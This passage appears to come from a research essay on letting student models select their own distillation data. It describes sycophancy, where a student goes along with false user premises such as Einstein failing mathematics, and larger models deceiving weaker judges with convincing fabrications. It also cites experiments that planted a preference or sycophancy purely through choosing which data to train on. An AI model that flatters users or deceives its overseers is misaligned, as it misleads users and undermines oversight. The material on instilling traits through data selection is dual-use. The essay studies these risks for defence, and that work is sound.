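Other experiments show that selection alone can create a preference. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on lists of random numbers and estimated how each number would affect its preference for elephants. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left out of the loss the 27% of numbers estimated to reduce that preference most. The new model named the elephant as its favorite animal 80% of the time, up from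 17% before training. Leaving out numbers chosen at random made almost no difference.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method, Logit-Linear Selection, which chooses from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A model scores each pair with and without a prompt such as "You are extremely sycophantic." The method keeps the pairs for which the prompt most increases the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Training on 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000 made models more sycophantic, including models other than the scorer. The calculation resembles IFD, which also compares a text's probability with and without context.

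In both cases the researchers chose data to produce a particular trait, but compatibility scores don't target any trait. Long and Paulo's effect was also much weaker when they computed the scores before any training, as most student selection does, with the elephant's share rising only to 25–28%. These results show that filtering harmless data can change a model's character, but they don't show that GRAPE or r-IFD would do so by accident.

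A fairly small experiment could settle the question. Researchers could use several teachers, one of them a copy of the student's base model with a harmless added preference. They could then train students on responses chosen at random, by likelihood, or by the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, and count how often each student expresses the preference.

Using several unrelated teachers may offer some protection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a technique that draws on several datasets for the same task. It keeps a trait from showing in the output when only a minority of the datasets carry it, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one of them. A student that consistently chose answers from the teacher most closely related to it would lose some of this variety.

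### Data that would correct the student

A preference for familiar text could also preserve a student's existing faults. Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school, which he didn't. One response accepts the premise and the other begins by correcting it. A student in the habit of going along with its users might give the first word of the accepting response a probability of 0.70 and the first word of the correction 0.05. If the responses have 200 tokens and are equally predictable after that, the correction's average loss is higher by

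$$\frac{\log(0.70/0.05)}{200} = 0.013$$

If wording again adds random differences with a standard deviation of 0.05, the student picks the correction about 40% of the time. In 1,000 such pairs, it would train on about 400 corrections, compared with 500 if it chose at random and 1,000 if a reliable fact-checker chose. Each choice is close to chance, but the bias is consistently against the correction, so the student gets less practice at what it does badly.

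Zhang and colleagues warn of a stronger version of this risk, in which training a base model only on its own responses can reinforce its biases and stop it gaining knowledge. GRAPE therefore takes its candidates from other models. But choosing the candidate closest to what the student would have written gives up some of the benefit of using other models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the gains from weak-to-strong training depend heavily on differences between the two models' knowledge. It also found that model judges favor models similar to themselves. If the same is true of students and teachers, the responses most familiar to the student may often add the least.

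GRAPE's results suggest that any such harm does not generally outweigh the benefits. Its students had a higher average score across knowledge, reasoning and coding tests than students trained on random responses. But an average could easily hide a fault that persists in a few kinds of question. A more direct test would compare the responses a student rejects with the student's known mistakes.

Favoring unfamiliar text wouldn't solve the problem, because a student model that lacks the right answer may be unable to distinguish a correction from an error. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio might keep more corrections, but it also selected the false date for the Suez Canal.

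### The student's score beside independent checks

The best argument for letting the student filter rewrites is that it provides information no other source has. An answer key can show that two solutions are correct, but not which one a particular base model will learn more from. If an independent check has already removed the false and unsafe responses, a poor choice among the rest makes training somewhat less efficient but does little other harm.

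The check should also be hard to fool with good writing. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether small models could detect deception by larger ones. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the judged models grew larger, because larger models produced more convincing fabrications. A system based on formal verification stayed above 90% accuracy, even when a 7-billion-parameter model judged a 72-billion-parameter one. Formal verification suits code and mathematics, but it doesn't suit most instruction data, which would still need trusted sources, human reviewers or a judge with a critic.

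The student could also help choose which examples get those checks. If it gives a name or a number in a revision a very low probability, then either the teacher has made a mistake or the student has something to learn, so the example should be checked rather than automatically discarded. Elasky and colleagues found much the same with critics, whose objections helped only when the judge verified them. This approach would require looking at the probabilities of individual tokens, because averaging over a long response hides the low ones, and it would still miss errors to which the student gives a high probability.

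Uzunoğlu and colleagues' work suggests that a small network might be able to tell from a student's activations whether a teacher's revision is correct. They found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solves fewer than 5% of problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, could still help select useful training data once a small network had learned to read its activations. A network for judging revisions would need labeled examples from a similar task, and theirs worked less well when the format of the task changed. They also tested it only on the weak model's own answers, so a first experiment could give a student pairs of revisions that differ in a single fact and measure how often the network picks the true one.
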